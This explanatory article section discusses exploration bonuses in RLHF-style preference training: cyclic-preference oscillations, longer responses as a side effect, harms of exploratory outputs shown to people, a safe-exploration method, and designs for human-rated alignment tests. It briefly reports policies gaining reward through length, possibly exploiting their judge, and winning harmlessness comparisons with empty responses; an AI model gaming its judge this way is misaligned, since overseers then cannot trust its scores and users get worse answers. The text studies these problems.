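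To test the theory, Chen, He and colleagues applied the formula for 3,000 rounds to preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of several qualities. They did not train a language model. Oscillations grew with α and with $\lambda/\beta$ in 118 sets of circular preferences, and variety fell almost to zero in 4,924 sets with a consistent order. The researchers based each preference on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness for one pair and correctness for another. This makes cycles more likely, so the 118 cases don't show how often real raters' preferences are circular.

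### Longer responses as a side effect

Exploration bonuses can also change traits that nobody intended to reward. In Chen and colleagues' three-round test, for example, responses were longer. The paper gives no unit for length, but AlpacaEval measures it in characters.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1,645 | 2,045 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 1,674 | 2,200 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 1,797 | 2,302 | 2,358 |

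The starting model's responses averaged 1,182 characters. Ordinary online training added 1,075, and the bonuses added only about 100 more. All three final models wrote longer responses than the much larger Llama-3-405B-Instruct, which averaged 1,988.

Chen and colleagues attribute the extra length to the bonus's push against comparison responses, but don't explain token by token how this happens. The push may act on the special token that ends a response. If the policy lowers the chance of stopping at the end of a comparison response from 90% to 45%, it halves the probability of that whole response without changing the probability of any of its words, and it will often keep writing past that point. Chen and colleagues expect that the half of the bonus they left out of their experiments would counteract the extra length.

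Extra length doesn't explain all of the improvement. SE-POPO's responses after two rounds were longer than plain DPO's after three, but they beat the starting model on fewer prompts (89.1% compared with 91.3%). Still, a reader in a hurry may prefer a shorter answer than the one a rater picks, so a higher reward gained through length is not clearly an improvement.

### The risk of showing people exploratory responses

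Exploration can cause harm during training, because someone has to read the responses. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a learner that explores by a consistent plan may do more harm than one that acts at random. An exploration bonus can make the policy explore this way, writing the same unfamiliar kind of response to many prompts. A trained rater can reject dangerous medical advice, but a user shown it in a comparison of two answers might follow it.

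Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method that aims to keep every policy safe during training, including the slightly altered policies that it uses to explore. It maximises

$$V_{\mathrm{help}}(\pi)+\eta\,\log\big(V_{\mathrm{safe}}(\pi)-b\big),$$

where $V_{\mathrm{help}}$ and $V_{\mathrm{safe}}$ are the policy's average helpfulness and harmlessness, $b$ is the minimum acceptable harmlessness and $\eta$ is a weight. As harmlessness approaches the minimum, the logarithm falls steeply and pushes the policy back. The method also uses a cautious estimate of the remaining safety margin, and limits each update so that it uses up at most half of that margin.

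The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with simulated raters. An earlier method, which enforces the safety limit only on average over training, broke it in 43.5% of its updates, while the new method never broke it. Staying within the limit reduced the gain in helpfulness, which rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with the new method and to 2.94 with the earlier one.

The guarantee applies to a policy's average harmlessness, so individual responses can still be harmful. The method also needs far more feedback than human raters could provide. With the published settings, 300 updates would take about 157 million simulated judgements, even though the experiment adjusted only eight parameters.

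### What a test of alignment would need

In most experiments on exploration, reward models or language models supply the labels and judge the results. Chen and colleagues defend using the same judge for both. They argue that in practice, human evaluators would also provide feedback during training and judge the final model, so a benchmark with a different judge reveals little about how well a method works. This is reasonable for measuring how efficiently a policy learns a given rater's preferences. But using the same judge can't show whether those preferences are mistaken, or whether the policy has learned to exploit the judge.

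Some studies use stricter evaluations. AERO and the tests of exploration bonuses also used AlpacaEval 2, whose judge played no part in training. Oh and colleagues included harmlessness among their tasks, but one of their policies kept a high win rate while giving empty responses, so a harmlessness test also needs to measure helpfulness. No published exploration study appears to combine human raters, separate measures of honesty and harmlessness, and judges not involved in training.

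Such a study could train one policy with active exploration and another with passive sampling, using the same number of human labels. Other people would then compare the two policies' responses. Their instructions could follow *Safe RLHF* (2023), in which raters first check each response against 14 categories of harm, then rank the two responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. To test honesty, people with time and access to sources could check factual claims. Some raters could wait to judge advice until they have seen its likely consequences, as in *RLHS*.

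Comparing overall quality would take only a few hundred human judgements. In the three-round test by Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO's final average reward on held-out prompts like those in training was 0.30 higher than plain DPO's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, SE-POPO would win about 57% of direct comparisons if it had that lead on every prompt. About 350 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting this advantage, though the researchers would also need several training runs to rule out chance differences in training.

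Rare harms are much harder to measure. If exploration raised the rate of dangerous responses from one to two in 1,000, people would have to check about 23,500 responses from each policy for the same chance of detecting the increase. A model could screen the responses and flag the suspicious ones for people to check, but people would also have to check a sample of the rest, because the screening model might miss the same harms as the reward model.
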